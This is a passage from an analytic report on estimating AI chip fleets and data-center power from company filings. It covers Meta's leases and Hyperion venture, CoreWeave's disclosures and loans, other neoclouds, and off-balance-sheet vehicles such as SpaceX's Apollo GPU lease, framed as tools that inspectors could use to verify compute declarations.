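Megawatts here measure IT power, the electricity that computing equipment alone draws. If a landlord quotes a building's total power, the analyst has to subtract the power used for cooling and other non-computing loads.

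The notes that Meta and Microsoft publish give dollar amounts but not megawatts, so the rent per megawatt has to come from other sources, such as landlords that announce both. In 2025, the data-center developer Applied Digital announced a lease of 400 megawatts to CoreWeave for about $11 billion over roughly 15 years, or $1.83 million per megawatt a year. In December 2025, another developer, Hut 8, announced a 15-year lease of 245 megawatts for $7.0 billion, or $1.90 million per megawatt a year.

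Dividing Hut 8's $7.0 billion lease by Applied Digital's rent per megawatt gives an estimate of 255 megawatts, 4 percent more than the actual 245. This is an easy test, because the two leases have similar dates, lengths and landlords. Rents vary more across the market. A tenant pays less for a bare building that it equips with its own power and cooling systems, and a shortage of power may have raised rents since 2025.

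Meta's July leases suit the method because their terms and start dates fall within narrow ranges. The middle column of the table uses the average of the two announced rents. The low column assumes a rent of $2.5 million, and the high column assumes $1.5 million.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments | $68 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| Lease term | 20 years | 19 years | 18 years |
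| Annual rent | $3.40 billion | $3.58 billion | $3.78 billion |
| Rent per megawatt | $2.5 million | $1.87 million | $1.5 million |
| IT power | 1,360 MW | 1,910 MW | 2,520 MW |
| GB200 GPUs that would fit | 650,000 | 915,000 | 1.2 million |
| Computing capacity | 1.6 million H100e | 2.3 million H100e | 3.0 million H100e |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's figure that a megawatt can run roughly 480 GB200 GPUs, which match about 1,210 H100s. In the middle case, the leases Meta signed in one month would provide space for about as much computing capacity as Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025.

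If rent rises by 3 percent a year, the average over a 19-year lease is about 32 percent above the first year's rent. An analyst who divided Meta's average annual rent by a landlord's first-year rent per megawatt would therefore overestimate the megawatts by about a third. The calculation above mostly avoids this error because the announced rents are also averages over the whole lease.

The number of chips is less certain than the number of megawatts. Meta expects these leases to start in 2027 and 2028, when it will probably be installing newer chips than the GB200. If 2028 chips did twice as much computation per watt as the GB200, the middle case would rise to 4.6 million H100e, although fewer chips would fit if each drew more power. For buildings that open several years from now, it may be better to estimate only the megawatts.

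Filling the space with 915,000 GPUs at $50,000 each would cost Meta about $46 billion, almost 13 times the yearly rent. Meta can delay that spending after it takes over the buildings, or use some of them for storage and ordinary servers.

### Different terms for the same building

The calculation is much less reliable for a company's whole portfolio, because the notes give only a range of lease terms. Meta's uncommenced leases run from just over one year to 30 years. The $355.7 billion corresponds to about 19,000 megawatts if the average term is 10 years, and about 9,500 if it is 20. Neither estimate accounts for the leases of energy and network infrastructure.

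The next table shows how the lease term affects the total for the 100-megawatt building described earlier. The rent is $187 million a year in every row. The last column gives the estimate of an analyst who knows the rent per megawatt but assumes a 15-year term.

| Actual term | Amount in the note | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $0.75 billion | 27 MW |
| 10 years | $1.87 billion | 67 MW |
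| 15 years | $2.81 billion | 100 MW |
| 20 years | $3.74 billion | 133 MW |
| 30 years | $5.61 billion | 200 MW |

Moody's reports that AI is leading companies to sign shorter data-center leases, with terms closer to the useful life of the equipment inside and options to renew. Meta's leases for its Hyperion campus, for example, commit it to $12.3 billion over four years but let it stay for up to 20. At the same yearly rent, the full 20 years would cost about $62 billion.

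A company includes a renewal period in the lease term only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70 percent. Some tenants will not take control of their buildings for two or three years, and the computing equipment they then install will last about four to six years. To renew, they may have to buy another generation of equipment, which can cost far more than the rent. Moody's accepts that a company can reasonably put its probability of renewing below 70 percent today.

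### Moody's case for adjusting the figures

A landlord would take a large risk by building a specialized data center for a tenant that might leave after four years. To reduce that risk, the tenant often gives a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves. If the agreed amount is $900 million and the building is worth $600 million, the tenant pays $300 million.

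The tenant pays under the guarantee only if it leaves and the building is worth less than the agreed amount. Under US rules, it records a liability for the guarantee only when such a payment is probable. A company that thinks it will probably renew, but is not reasonably certain, can therefore leave both the renewal rent and the guarantee out of its reported liabilities. Moody's objects that the company is likely to pay one or the other, since it will either stay and owe more rent or leave and perhaps owe money under the guarantee. If Moody's thinks the reported liability is too low, it may add the likely payments to its own measure of the company's debt.

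Moody's also objects that a company may not have to update its estimate of the guarantee payment while the renewal remains uncertain, so investors could miss a growing risk for years. Moody's thinks investors should see material changes in the expected payment even while the lease seems likely to continue.

To estimate megawatts rather than debt, an analyst should divide the reported total by the term the company used in its accounts, even if the company will probably stay longer. Dividing $12.3 billion by 20 years instead of four would make the Hyperion leases look like a fifth of their true size. The likely term, including renewals, helps estimate how long the capacity will remain available. A large guarantee makes leaving more expensive, so it is some evidence that the tenant will stay.

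### Start dates as late as 2036

A lease total combines buildings that will open within months with others that are a decade away. Meta expects its leases that have not yet started to begin between late 2026 and 2036. Microsoft's latest range runs to June 2034, the end of its fiscal year 2034. Oracle expects all of its leases to start by May 2029, the end of its fiscal year 2029. Oracle's leased capacity may therefore arrive sooner on average than Meta's, but an analyst would need a schedule of start dates to be sure.

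Amazon splits its payments on leases that have not yet started by year, which roughly shows when those leases will start. If the payments rose from $2 billion in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028, for example, that would suggest new leases were adding about $3 billion a year in rent, which corresponds to roughly 1,600 megawatts. The true figure could be higher, because a lease that starts in October contributes only three months of rent to its first year.

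Delays like the one Microsoft reported for the September quarter are another reason for caution, since a building can't run chips without a power connection, whatever the contract requires. Lease start dates are best read as the earliest likely dates for new capacity.

### Future space and present chips

Lease notes are most useful for estimating how much computing a company could run in two or three years, because the payments are mostly binding and a listed company has to report large leases well before the chips arrive. Leases also help inspectors because each one applies to an identified asset. The published notes do not list addresses, but the underlying contracts specify the buildings, so an inspector who could read the contracts would know where to look for chips.

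Lease notes are poor evidence of how many chips a company has today. An uncommenced lease covers space that the company can't use yet. The lease totals on the balance sheet include offices as well as data centers, and they leave out buildings the company owns. That omission makes companies hard to compare, since Oracle leases its data centers while Meta builds many of its own.

An inspector could still use old lease notes to check a later declaration. Suppose that in 2029 Meta declared 400,000 GB200s in the buildings it leased in July 2026. Those GPUs would need about 840 megawatts, but even the low estimate for the buildings is 1,360 megawatts. Ordinary servers, late construction or empty halls could account for the remaining 520 megawatts, as could roughly 250,000 undeclared GPUs. The inspector could not tell from the accounts which explanation was right, but would have a reason to visit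 the buildings.

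## Counting chips from the filings of specialist AI cloud companies

Much of the uncertainty in estimates for hyperscalers comes from separating AI chips from everything else those companies buy. Neoclouds mostly avoid this problem because renting out AI chips is nearly their whole business. At CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, technology equipment made up 65 percent of gross property and equipment in March 2026, and another 23 percent was construction in progress, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). CoreWeave has also published how many GPUs it was running at the end of three years. Epoch AI used those counts to calculate how much power each GPU needs, then estimated later fleets from power alone.

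### From megawatts to GPUs

The prospectus that CoreWeave filed in March 2025, before its stock market listing, gave these figures:

| End of year | GPUs | Power | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

During 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI uses this figure as the power needed by each H100 or similar H200, including its share of the server and network. It estimates that these Hopper-generation chips made up 95 percent of the GPUs Nvidia sold that year, and CoreWeave did not install the next generation, Blackwell, until early 2025. Hardware specifications give almost the same result. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, and adding 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 1,454 watts.

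Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, and the numbers support this. If CoreWeave's figures also included cooling and other building loads equal to 25 percent of IT power, only about 1,180 watts would be left for each GPU, which is less than the server alone needs per GPU.

The estimate for 2023 is also very close to the 53,000 GPUs that CoreWeave reported. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 GPUs during 2023 and filled 65 megawatts with H100s. At 1,472 watts each, that is about 44,200 H100s, and the 8,500 older GPUs still running bring the total to 52,700.

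For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power. It added 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the four quarters, which brought the total to 850. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought each type of GPU in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a deployment lag that shrinks from one quarter to about five weeks over the year. It puts IT power at 2,080 watts for a B200, the GPU in a GB200 rack, and 2,258 watts for the later B300. The number of new GPUs is then

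GPUs added = power added ÷ average power per GPU

For example, if 20 percent of the new GPUs were H100s, 40 percent B200s and 40 percent B300s, the average would be about 2,030 watts per GPU, and 260 megawatts would run 128,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates that about 247,000 new GPUs were added over all of 2025, bringing the running fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the new GPUs were Blackwells.

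The 90 percent interval, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, is only 3 percent either side of the estimate. It does not account for the possibility that CoreWeave's mix of GPUs differed from that of Nvidia's other customers. If 60 percent of the new GPUs were Blackwells, the fleet would be about 748,000 H100e, and if 90 percent were, it would be about 807,000. The mix has a limited effect because Blackwells need more power, so fewer of them fit into a given number of megawatts, which partly offsets their higher speed.

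### Three checks on the estimate

Epoch AI checks its estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers pay for 80 percent of the hours, and that new GPUs come online at a steady rate through each quarter. Under these assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

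This check gives only limited support to Epoch AI's estimate, because about $3.5 billion of the $4.93 billion in implied revenue comes from the roughly 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed for 2024. The 2025 additions, which Epoch AI had to estimate, account for only about $1.4 billion. If Epoch AI had overestimated them by a quarter, correcting the error would lower the implied revenue by only about 6 percent. Assuming that customers pay for 90 percent of the hours instead of 80 percent would raise it by more than 12 percent.

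Epoch AI also compares CoreWeave with Oracle's Abilene data center, which it estimates had 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would correspond to 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below the main estimate.

That agreement may be partly a coincidence. Abilene uses Blackwells, while well over half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers, which provide only about 680 H100e per megawatt. Abilene should therefore have provided much more computing per megawatt. A fully equipped Abilene would have had over 700,000 H100e by Epoch AI's own figure of about 1,210 H100e per megawatt for GB200s. Perhaps some of its halls had power but not yet all their chips. If CoreWeave's newest halls were also missing chips, its fleet would be smaller than 781,000 H100e.

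The asset note allows another check, which Epoch AI does not use. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 310,000 Hoppers and 186,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025. At $35,000 per Hopper and $50,000 per Blackwell, including servers and networking, they would have cost about $20.2 billion. CoreWeave reported $20.9 billion of technology equipment. The match depends on the assumed prices, which CoreWeave does not publish, and CoreWeave also owns some equipment unrelated to GPUs. But the reported cost does not depend on rents, utilization or megawatts, so it is useful independent support for the estimate.

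### GPUs waiting for power

A count based on running data centers leaves out GPUs that CoreWeave has bought but not switched on. Epoch AI adds an allowance for these, but its published figures are inconsistent. It says CoreWeave had 79,000 such GPUs at the end of 2025 in addition to 497,000 already running, which makes about 576,000, but it gives the total as about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e.

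The most likely explanation is a mislabeled unit. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave would add 145 to 200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 and had already bought about 40 percent of the GPUs for it. That 40 percent comes to 58 to 80 megawatts, enough for roughly 26,000 to 38,000 Blackwells. At 2.53 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, they would provide 65,000 to 97,000 H100e, so 79,000 makes sense as a number of H100e. Even with the unit corrected, the published totals for GPUs and H100e don't match exactly. For now, an analyst should use the 497,000 running GPUs and treat the stock in storage as a separate and much rougher estimate.

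CoreWeave's accounts also suggest that the stock could have been larger than Epoch AI's inputs imply. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $9.4 billion of construction in progress. A stock of 26,000 to 38,000 GPUs would have cost at most $1.9 billion, a fifth of that amount. If half of the construction in progress was GPU servers, CoreWeave had about 94,000 GPUs not yet in service. The filing does not disclose how much of the $9.4 billion was data-center construction.

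### The fleet in September 2026

CoreWeave has doubled its running power since the end of 2025. CoreWeave (2026) reported adding nearly 500 megawatts in the three months to June, which implies a total of about 1.0 gigawatts in March. The September figures come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), published in a newsletter on data-center finance.

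| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power | 850 MW | about 1.0 GW | 1.5 GW | over 1.7 GW |
| Contract backlog | $66.8 billion | $98.8 billion (a slightly narrower measure) | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Debt | $21.4 billion | $24.9 billion | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion |

If every GPU that CoreWeave added in the first nine months of 2026 was a B300, the extra 850 megawatts would run about 376,000 of them. The fleet would then be about 870,000 GPUs, or 1.7 million H100e if a B300 counts the same as a GB200 GPU. Applying Abilene's ratio to the whole fleet instead gives about 1.5 million H100e. CoreWeave (2026) gives its power as rounded minimums such as "1.5GW+", which adds some error. CoreWeave has also begun running Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, so converting from megawatts will need new figures for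 power and speed.

Revenue is again roughly consistent with the estimated fleet. In the quarter to September, CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent from a year earlier to $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). At Epoch AI's 2025 rents and utilization, the estimated fleet would have earned about $3.85 billion.

Changes in revenue are a poor guide to changes in the number of chips. CoreWeave's revenue rose by 42 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its average active power rose by about 28 percent. Managers said that prices rose by about 25 percent across products in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter, and that older GPUs cost 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. Customers on existing fixed-price contracts do not pay these increases, but an analyst who assumed constant rents would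 still overestimate the growth of the fleet.

A company can also spend heavily before it has the power to run what it buys. CoreWeave's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $14.5 billion, partly because it took deliveries early, but it added only about 200 megawatts. That is enough to run about 89,000 B300s, which would cost $4.4 billion at $50,000 each. The gap is smaller over nine months. CoreWeave paid $23.6 billion in cash for property and equipment, and the 376,000 GPUs it switched on would have cost about $18.8 billion. The rest could have paid for buildings, power equipment or GPUs that were not yet running.

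### Contracts and leases for later years

CoreWeave's backlog is the revenue it expects from signed contracts. Its March filing gives a rough timetable for $98.8 billion of this revenue: 36 percent within two years, 39 percent in the two years after that, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. The middle portion comes to about $19.3 billion a year, which would rent about 730,000 GPUs year-round at $3 per GPU per hour. CoreWeave was running roughly 560,000 in March. The true number could be lower than 730,000 because newer GPUs rent for more.

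AI cloud companies and their customers both report some of the same contracts, which the customers list as commitments, so an analyst who added the two together would count those contracts twice. Meta, for example, initially committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031.

CoreWeave's lease note is more helpful than Meta's or Microsoft's because it gives megawatts for some of the buildings. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, and in March 2026 it had $40.7 billion. Those totals leave out two groups of leases whose rent depends on what the landlord spends on construction. One covers a single site with 525 megawatts, for which CoreWeave expects to pay $18.7 billion to $19.6 billion over 16 years. The other covers 363 megawatts, and CoreWeave gives no total payment for it.

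CoreWeave's rent at the single site is between $2.2 million and $2.3 million per megawatt a year, which gives another rate for converting rent into power. It is about a fifth higher than the $1.87 million in the two 2025 leases used for Meta's buildings, and the difference would be larger if the 525 megawatts included cooling. At CoreWeave's rate, the leases Meta signed in July 2026 would provide about 1,570 megawatts instead of 1,910.

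At the same rent and a 15-year term, CoreWeave's $40.7 billion would cover about 1,190 megawatts. Adding the two separate groups brings the total to about 2.1 gigawatts. In June, CoreWeave had about 3.7 gigawatts under contract and 1.5 gigawatts running, so 2.2 gigawatts were not yet running. The dates differ by three months, and CoreWeave's leases run from 5 to 16 years, so the close agreement is partly luck.

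By September, CoreWeave had contracted more than 4.6 gigawatts of power, but it did not raise its forecast of having just over 1.85 gigawatts running by the end of the year. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Grid connections and permits may delay some of it for years.

### Loans secured on GPUs

Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, and the loan terms contain information that hyperscalers rarely have reason to publish. In March 2026, a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion in stages, mainly to buy and install computing equipment. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all of its assets. If the subsidiary cannot repay the loan, the lenders generally cannot demand repayment from CoreWeave itself.

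The agreement limits the loan based on the cost of the equipment. If the loan cannot exceed that cost, borrowing the full $8.5 billion would require at least $8.5 billion of equipment, or about 170,000 GPUs at $50,000 each. This minimum is rough because the loan can also cover installation and fees. By the end of March, the subsidiary had borrowed only $1.3 billion, enough for about 25,000 GPUs.

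The outstanding balance is less useful for older loans, because repayments reduce it without removing any GPUs. CoreWeave owed $1.55 billion on its first loan of this type at the end of 2025 and $1.44 billion three months later. An analyst therefore needs the amount that CoreWeave originally borrowed. CoreWeave merges these subsidiaries' accounts into its own, so its asset note already includes their GPUs.

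Lenders probably know much more about the chips than appears in public filings. Under the March agreement, when repayments begin depends on whether each data-center site meets its delivery requirements, so someone has to track deliveries site by site. Those records would help an inspector find particular batches of GPUs, including any that had arrived but were not yet running.

### Disclosure at other neoclouds

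CoreWeave is unusually large. It has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. The smaller companies also disclose different information.

IREN, a publicly traded company that began as a bitcoin miner, announced in September 2025 that it had about 23,000 GPUs installed or on order and listed them by type. An analyst therefore doesn't have to guess how many GPUs fit into a megawatt, but still has to separate installed GPUs from orders. Nebius, also publicly traded, describes its growth mainly in megawatts and annualized revenue, so an analyst has to convert those figures into chips, as with CoreWeave. Nscale, a British company that was private at the time, announced in October 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300 GPUs. These are future deliveries, so an analyst should not add them to a count of existing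 chips.

An inspector may have no accounts to start from when a neocloud is private. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. Comparing orders with installed chips requires order records and a physical count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server makers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

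### Customers behind the chips

CoreWeave's filings are much more useful for counting its own GPUs than for identifying who uses them. The company reports the revenue share of every customer that accounts for at least 10 percent, but it labels these customers with letters instead of names. Customer A provided 72 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. A year later, Customer A provided 45 percent and Customer B 20 percent. CoreWeave warns that the letters may refer to different customers in different reports.

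Customer A's 45 percent came to about $935 million in the first quarter of 2026. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that amount would rent between 144,000 and 217,000 GPUs. If an inspector knew that Customer A was a developer that had declared only 100,000 GPUs at CoreWeave, the developer would have to explain the difference. But Customer A could be a hyperscaler that resells the capacity, and then its name would not reveal who uses the GPUs.

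Unpaid bills can reveal a large customer slightly before revenue does. In March 2026, Customer C accounted for 22 percent of what customers owed CoreWeave but had provided less than 10 percent of the quarter's revenue. It may have just started using a large amount of capacity, or CoreWeave may have billed it in advance.

The backlog has also become less concentrated. CoreWeave told investors that its largest customer's share fell from about 85 percent at the start of 2025 to about 35 percent by the third quarter. This makes users harder to trace, because fewer customers reach the 10 percent disclosure threshold.

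The dollar threshold rises with revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, a customer could rent about 15,000 GPUs at $3 an hour before it reached 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it could rent about 55,000 at the same price without appearing in the list of large customers, even under a letter in place of its name. That is nearly three times the 20,000 undeclared GPUs in the opening example.

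## Chips and buildings held by special-purpose vehicles

CoreWeave's asset note covers the GPUs that its subsidiaries hold. Other companies use buildings or chips owned by special-purpose vehicles that they leave out of their own accounts. Meta does this with its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and a vehicle has agreed to buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment for SpaceX to rent. A company must include a vehicle in its accounts if it controls the vehicle under accounting rules, regardless of what the computers run.

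### How a vehicle works

Investors provide part of a special-purpose vehicle's money and lenders provide the rest. The vehicle builds a data center or buys chips, which it leases to a tenant. The rent covers interest and loan repayments, and the investors receive what is left.

Lenders therefore care a great deal about who has promised to pay. CoreWeave pays about 7 percent on a loan secured on equipment that serves Meta, but 9 to 15 percent on loans that it guarantees itself (Cape Fear Advisors, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, 2026). If a tenant has weak credit, or can leave before the lenders get their money back, the lenders may want a guarantor to cover part of any loss. The guarantor can be the tenant or a company that hopes to sell chips to the tenant.

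The tenant can use expensive assets without itself borrowing the money to pay for them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank considers the tenant's promises "debt-like in economic terms". These promises still stay off the tenant's balance sheet until the lease starts.

### Who must consolidate

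A company that consolidates a vehicle adds all the vehicle's assets and debts to its own balance sheet, even if it owns only part of the vehicle. For an ordinary subsidiary, the majority of votes usually settles the matter. Votes mean little in a vehicle whose contracts fix most decisions in advance, so US rules have a separate category, the variable interest entity, with a two-part test. As deepquarry, in *Beyond the hype*, explains, a company is the "primary beneficiary", and must consolidate the entity, if

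- it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and
- it has to absorb losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant.

A company that meets only one part of the test does not consolidate the vehicle, so a tenant that would bear most of the losses can keep it off its balance sheet if someone else controls the most important activities. The result then depends largely on which activities count as most important, which was the hard question in Meta's case.

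### Meta's Hyperion venture

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop and own the Hyperion campus. The funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. The partners expect development to cost about $27 billion and have each committed to pay their share.

Beignet Investor, the holding company that owns the Blue Owl stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. That is more than the expected cost of the campus, and $5.7 billion more than the funds' 80 percent share of it. Interest probably explains much of the difference. At the bonds' yield of 6.58 percent, Beignet owes about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly $5.7 billion between the sale and the start of 2029, when Meta's leases begin. An analyst who treated the bond total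 as the cost of the buildings would overestimate that cost.

The $12.31 billion of rent that Meta owes for its first four-year terms is too little to repay the bonds. Meta would pay about $3.1 billion a year, and the Blue Owl side would receive $2.5 billion of that. After interest, about $0.7 billion a year would be left for repayment, so Beignet would still owe nearly $25 billion after four years.

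The bondholders therefore depend on Meta to renew, on the campus keeping its value, or on Meta's residual value guarantees. The guaranteed values total about $28 billion and fall over time. Meta would owe a shortfall only if it left a property and certain other conditions were met.

Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion and lists what it includes:

| Part of the exposure | Amount in March 2026 |
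|---|---|
| Meta's stake in the venture | $2.37 billion |
| Rent for the first lease terms | $12.31 billion |
| Maximum guarantee | about $28 billion |
| Money Meta still has to put in | about $3.3 billion |

Meta does not publish the last amount separately. Subtracting the other three amounts from the total gives a figure close to the $3.0 billion that Meta would still owe on a 20 percent share of $27 billion.

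The total is 70 percent more than the cost of the campus because the rent and the guarantee apply to the same buildings. Meta could owe both if it paid four years' rent and then left a campus that had lost all its value. The total is useful to a creditor who wants to know the worst case, but it is a poor figure for estimating capacity, and the annual rent is better for that. At the $1.87 million per megawatt used earlier for Meta's other leases, $3.1 billion a year would pay for about 1,650 megawatts of IT power, enough to run about 790,000 GB200 GPUs.

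### The argument over consolidation

Meta has $46 billion at stake, so its losses could be significant and its case depends on the first part of the test. Meta concluded that remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, affects the venture's performance most, and it says it does not have the power to direct that work. It is therefore not the primary beneficiary and leaves the venture's assets and debts off its balance sheet, apart from its own stake.

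Meta's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. The rent is largely fixed for the first four years, so the owners' returns from the venture will depend mostly on what happens afterwards, when a new tenant might pay much less than Meta did or a buyer might pay much more than the campus cost.

But the venture has to find a new tenant only if Meta chooses to leave, and Meta also manages the construction and the property. If Meta leaves, the guarantee makes it responsible for much of any fall in value, so a bad sale would hurt Meta at least as much as the owners who negotiated it. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) similarly argues that keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet is hard to reconcile with the economic risk that bond investors believed they were taking.

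Meta's choice of remarketing as the most important activity is also in some tension with its judgment about the guarantee. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. If that is because Meta expects to stay, remarketing is unlikely for many years and seems an odd choice. Meta could reply that it might well leave but expects the campus to be worth more than the guaranteed amount. Both judgments would then hold, but they would depend on another tenant or buyer paying a good price for a specialized campus.

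The critics seem to have the better economic argument, but the accounting rule requires power as well as risk, and a tenant's right to renew doesn't let it run the landlord's business. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment and gave an unqualified opinion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026) reports that EY also listed the question as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that involve difficult judgment, and described auditing Meta's conclusion as "especially challenging". Slashdot's account, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that auditors rarely list a single prominent deal at a major client as a critical audit matter.

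### What Hyperion does to a chip estimate

The dispute matters much less to someone counting chips than to a bondholder. The venture owns a campus and leases properties on it to Meta. Meta will presumably buy most of the servers itself and include them in its capex. At $50,000 per GPU, 790,000 GPUs would cost about $40 billion, more than the campus.

Meta's capex may be easier to convert into a chip count because it excludes the venture. Meta's stake grew by $0.54 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which matches the $544 million in its cash flow statement for purchases of investments in private companies. If that was Meta's 20 percent share of the owners' contributions, the venture raised about $2.7 billion from them in the quarter. Had Meta consolidated the venture and the money gone straight into construction, Meta's capex would have been about 14 percent higher with no additional chips.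 An analyst who applied the usual server share to the higher figure would have overestimated the number of chips.

The effect could reverse. The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, companies may gradually have to recognize debt now held off their balance sheets. It compares this with the last financial crisis, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet in December 2007. If Meta concluded in a later quarter that it had become the primary beneficiary, up to $27 billion of property could appear on its balance sheet at once. The increase would look like a burst of construction, although Meta would have gained no new capacity.

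Meta is preparing at least one more arrangement of this kind. The $1.48 billion of data-center assets that it planned to dispose of in March 2026, mostly land and unfinished construction, will go to a third party with which it plans to develop data centers. A fall in Meta's construction in progress can therefore mean that a building has changed owners but Meta still plans to use it.

### When the vehicle owns the chips

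A vehicle that owns chips causes a more serious problem, because the purchase never enters the user's capex. SpaceX's new lease is the largest example. An entity managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo Global Management will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. The GPUs will be from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, and deliveries should begin in the first half of 2027.

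According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of the terms, SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost of each batch before the vehicle buys it, or about $7.7 billion in total. The vehicle finances the remaining $43.6 billion, and SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of that each quarter, about $2.3 billion once it has received all the equipment, plus interest at about 8.28 percent. The interest adds $8 billion to $9 billion over the life of the lease, so SpaceX will pay about $60 billion for $51.3 billion of equipment. An analyst who converted the total payments into GPUs at the purchase price would overcount them by about 17 percent.

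The deal has also produced three large figures for the same chips, and adding them together would give a misleading total of about $135 billion. In October, SpaceX announced a commitment with about $40 billion of principal payments. In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs sold about $44 billion of notes to pay for the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). In December, SpaceX signed the lease for up to $51.3 billion. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) compares October's principal with the equivalent $43.6 billion in the signed lease, an increase of about 9 percent.

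Faisal (2026) points out in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* that SpaceX's filing gives neither the number of chips nor the data centers that will house them. At the $50,000 per GPU typical of GB200 racks, $51.3 billion would buy about 1 million GPUs. If Vera Rubin systems cost twice as much per GPU, it would buy about 510,000. Even the lower number is large for SpaceX, whose servers and networking equipment had cost $22.7 billion in total by the end of 2025.

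These chips will probably return to SpaceX's balance sheet. secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026) describes the deal as a finance lease, and the terms fit. Each lease runs for a little over five years from delivery, according to The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). SpaceX depreciates servers over five to six years, so the lease covers more than 80 percent of even the six-year life, above the usual 75 percent threshold for a finance lease. The payments also cover the full cost of the equipment.

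Many companies that lease chips from special-purpose vehicles likely have to record something very like a purchase. Chips lose value quickly, and lenders want their money back while the chips are still worth something. A lease long enough to repay them tends to use up most of the chips' life. A data center can last for decades, so a four-year lease leaves most of its life to the owner.

The cash SpaceX spends on property and equipment will probably not include the $43.6 billion that the vehicle finances. If SpaceX defined capex as Meta does, it would count the repayments over nearly five years. If it used Microsoft's definition, it would count the equipment as each batch arrived. Meta's asset note lists finance leases separately from servers, at $8.8 billion in March 2026. If SpaceX did the same, an analyst who checked only the servers line would miss up to a million GPUs.

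The GPUs in xAI's earlier deal with Valor also stayed on the books because PwC treated the deal as a loan. In both of SpaceX's large arrangements, the vehicle changes where the chips appear in the accounts but probably does not remove them.

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was seeking to move about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors through a new vehicle, according to KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*. The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026) adds that Amazon was already installing the Grace Blackwell chips and would lease them back. Amazon was still gauging investors' interest at the time.

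At $50,000 per GPU, $8 billion would cover about 160,000 GPUs, or 405,000 H100e. That is about 16 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Amazon owned at the end of 2025. Because Amazon bought the chips first, its past capex would still include them after a sale. The equipment cost in its asset note would fall, unless its accountants decided, as PwC did for xAI, that the sale had not transferred control. An analyst who added the vehicle's chips to a count based on Amazon's capex would count them twice.

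### Chip suppliers that finance or guarantee their customers

In June 2026, Broadcom went beyond selling chips to a vehicle and set up the AI XPV Platform with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone. Apollo (2026) announced a first transaction of $35 billion for Anthropic, to provide more than 1 gigawatt of computing at sites associated with the cloud company Fluidstack. The partners want the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for customers including OpenAI.

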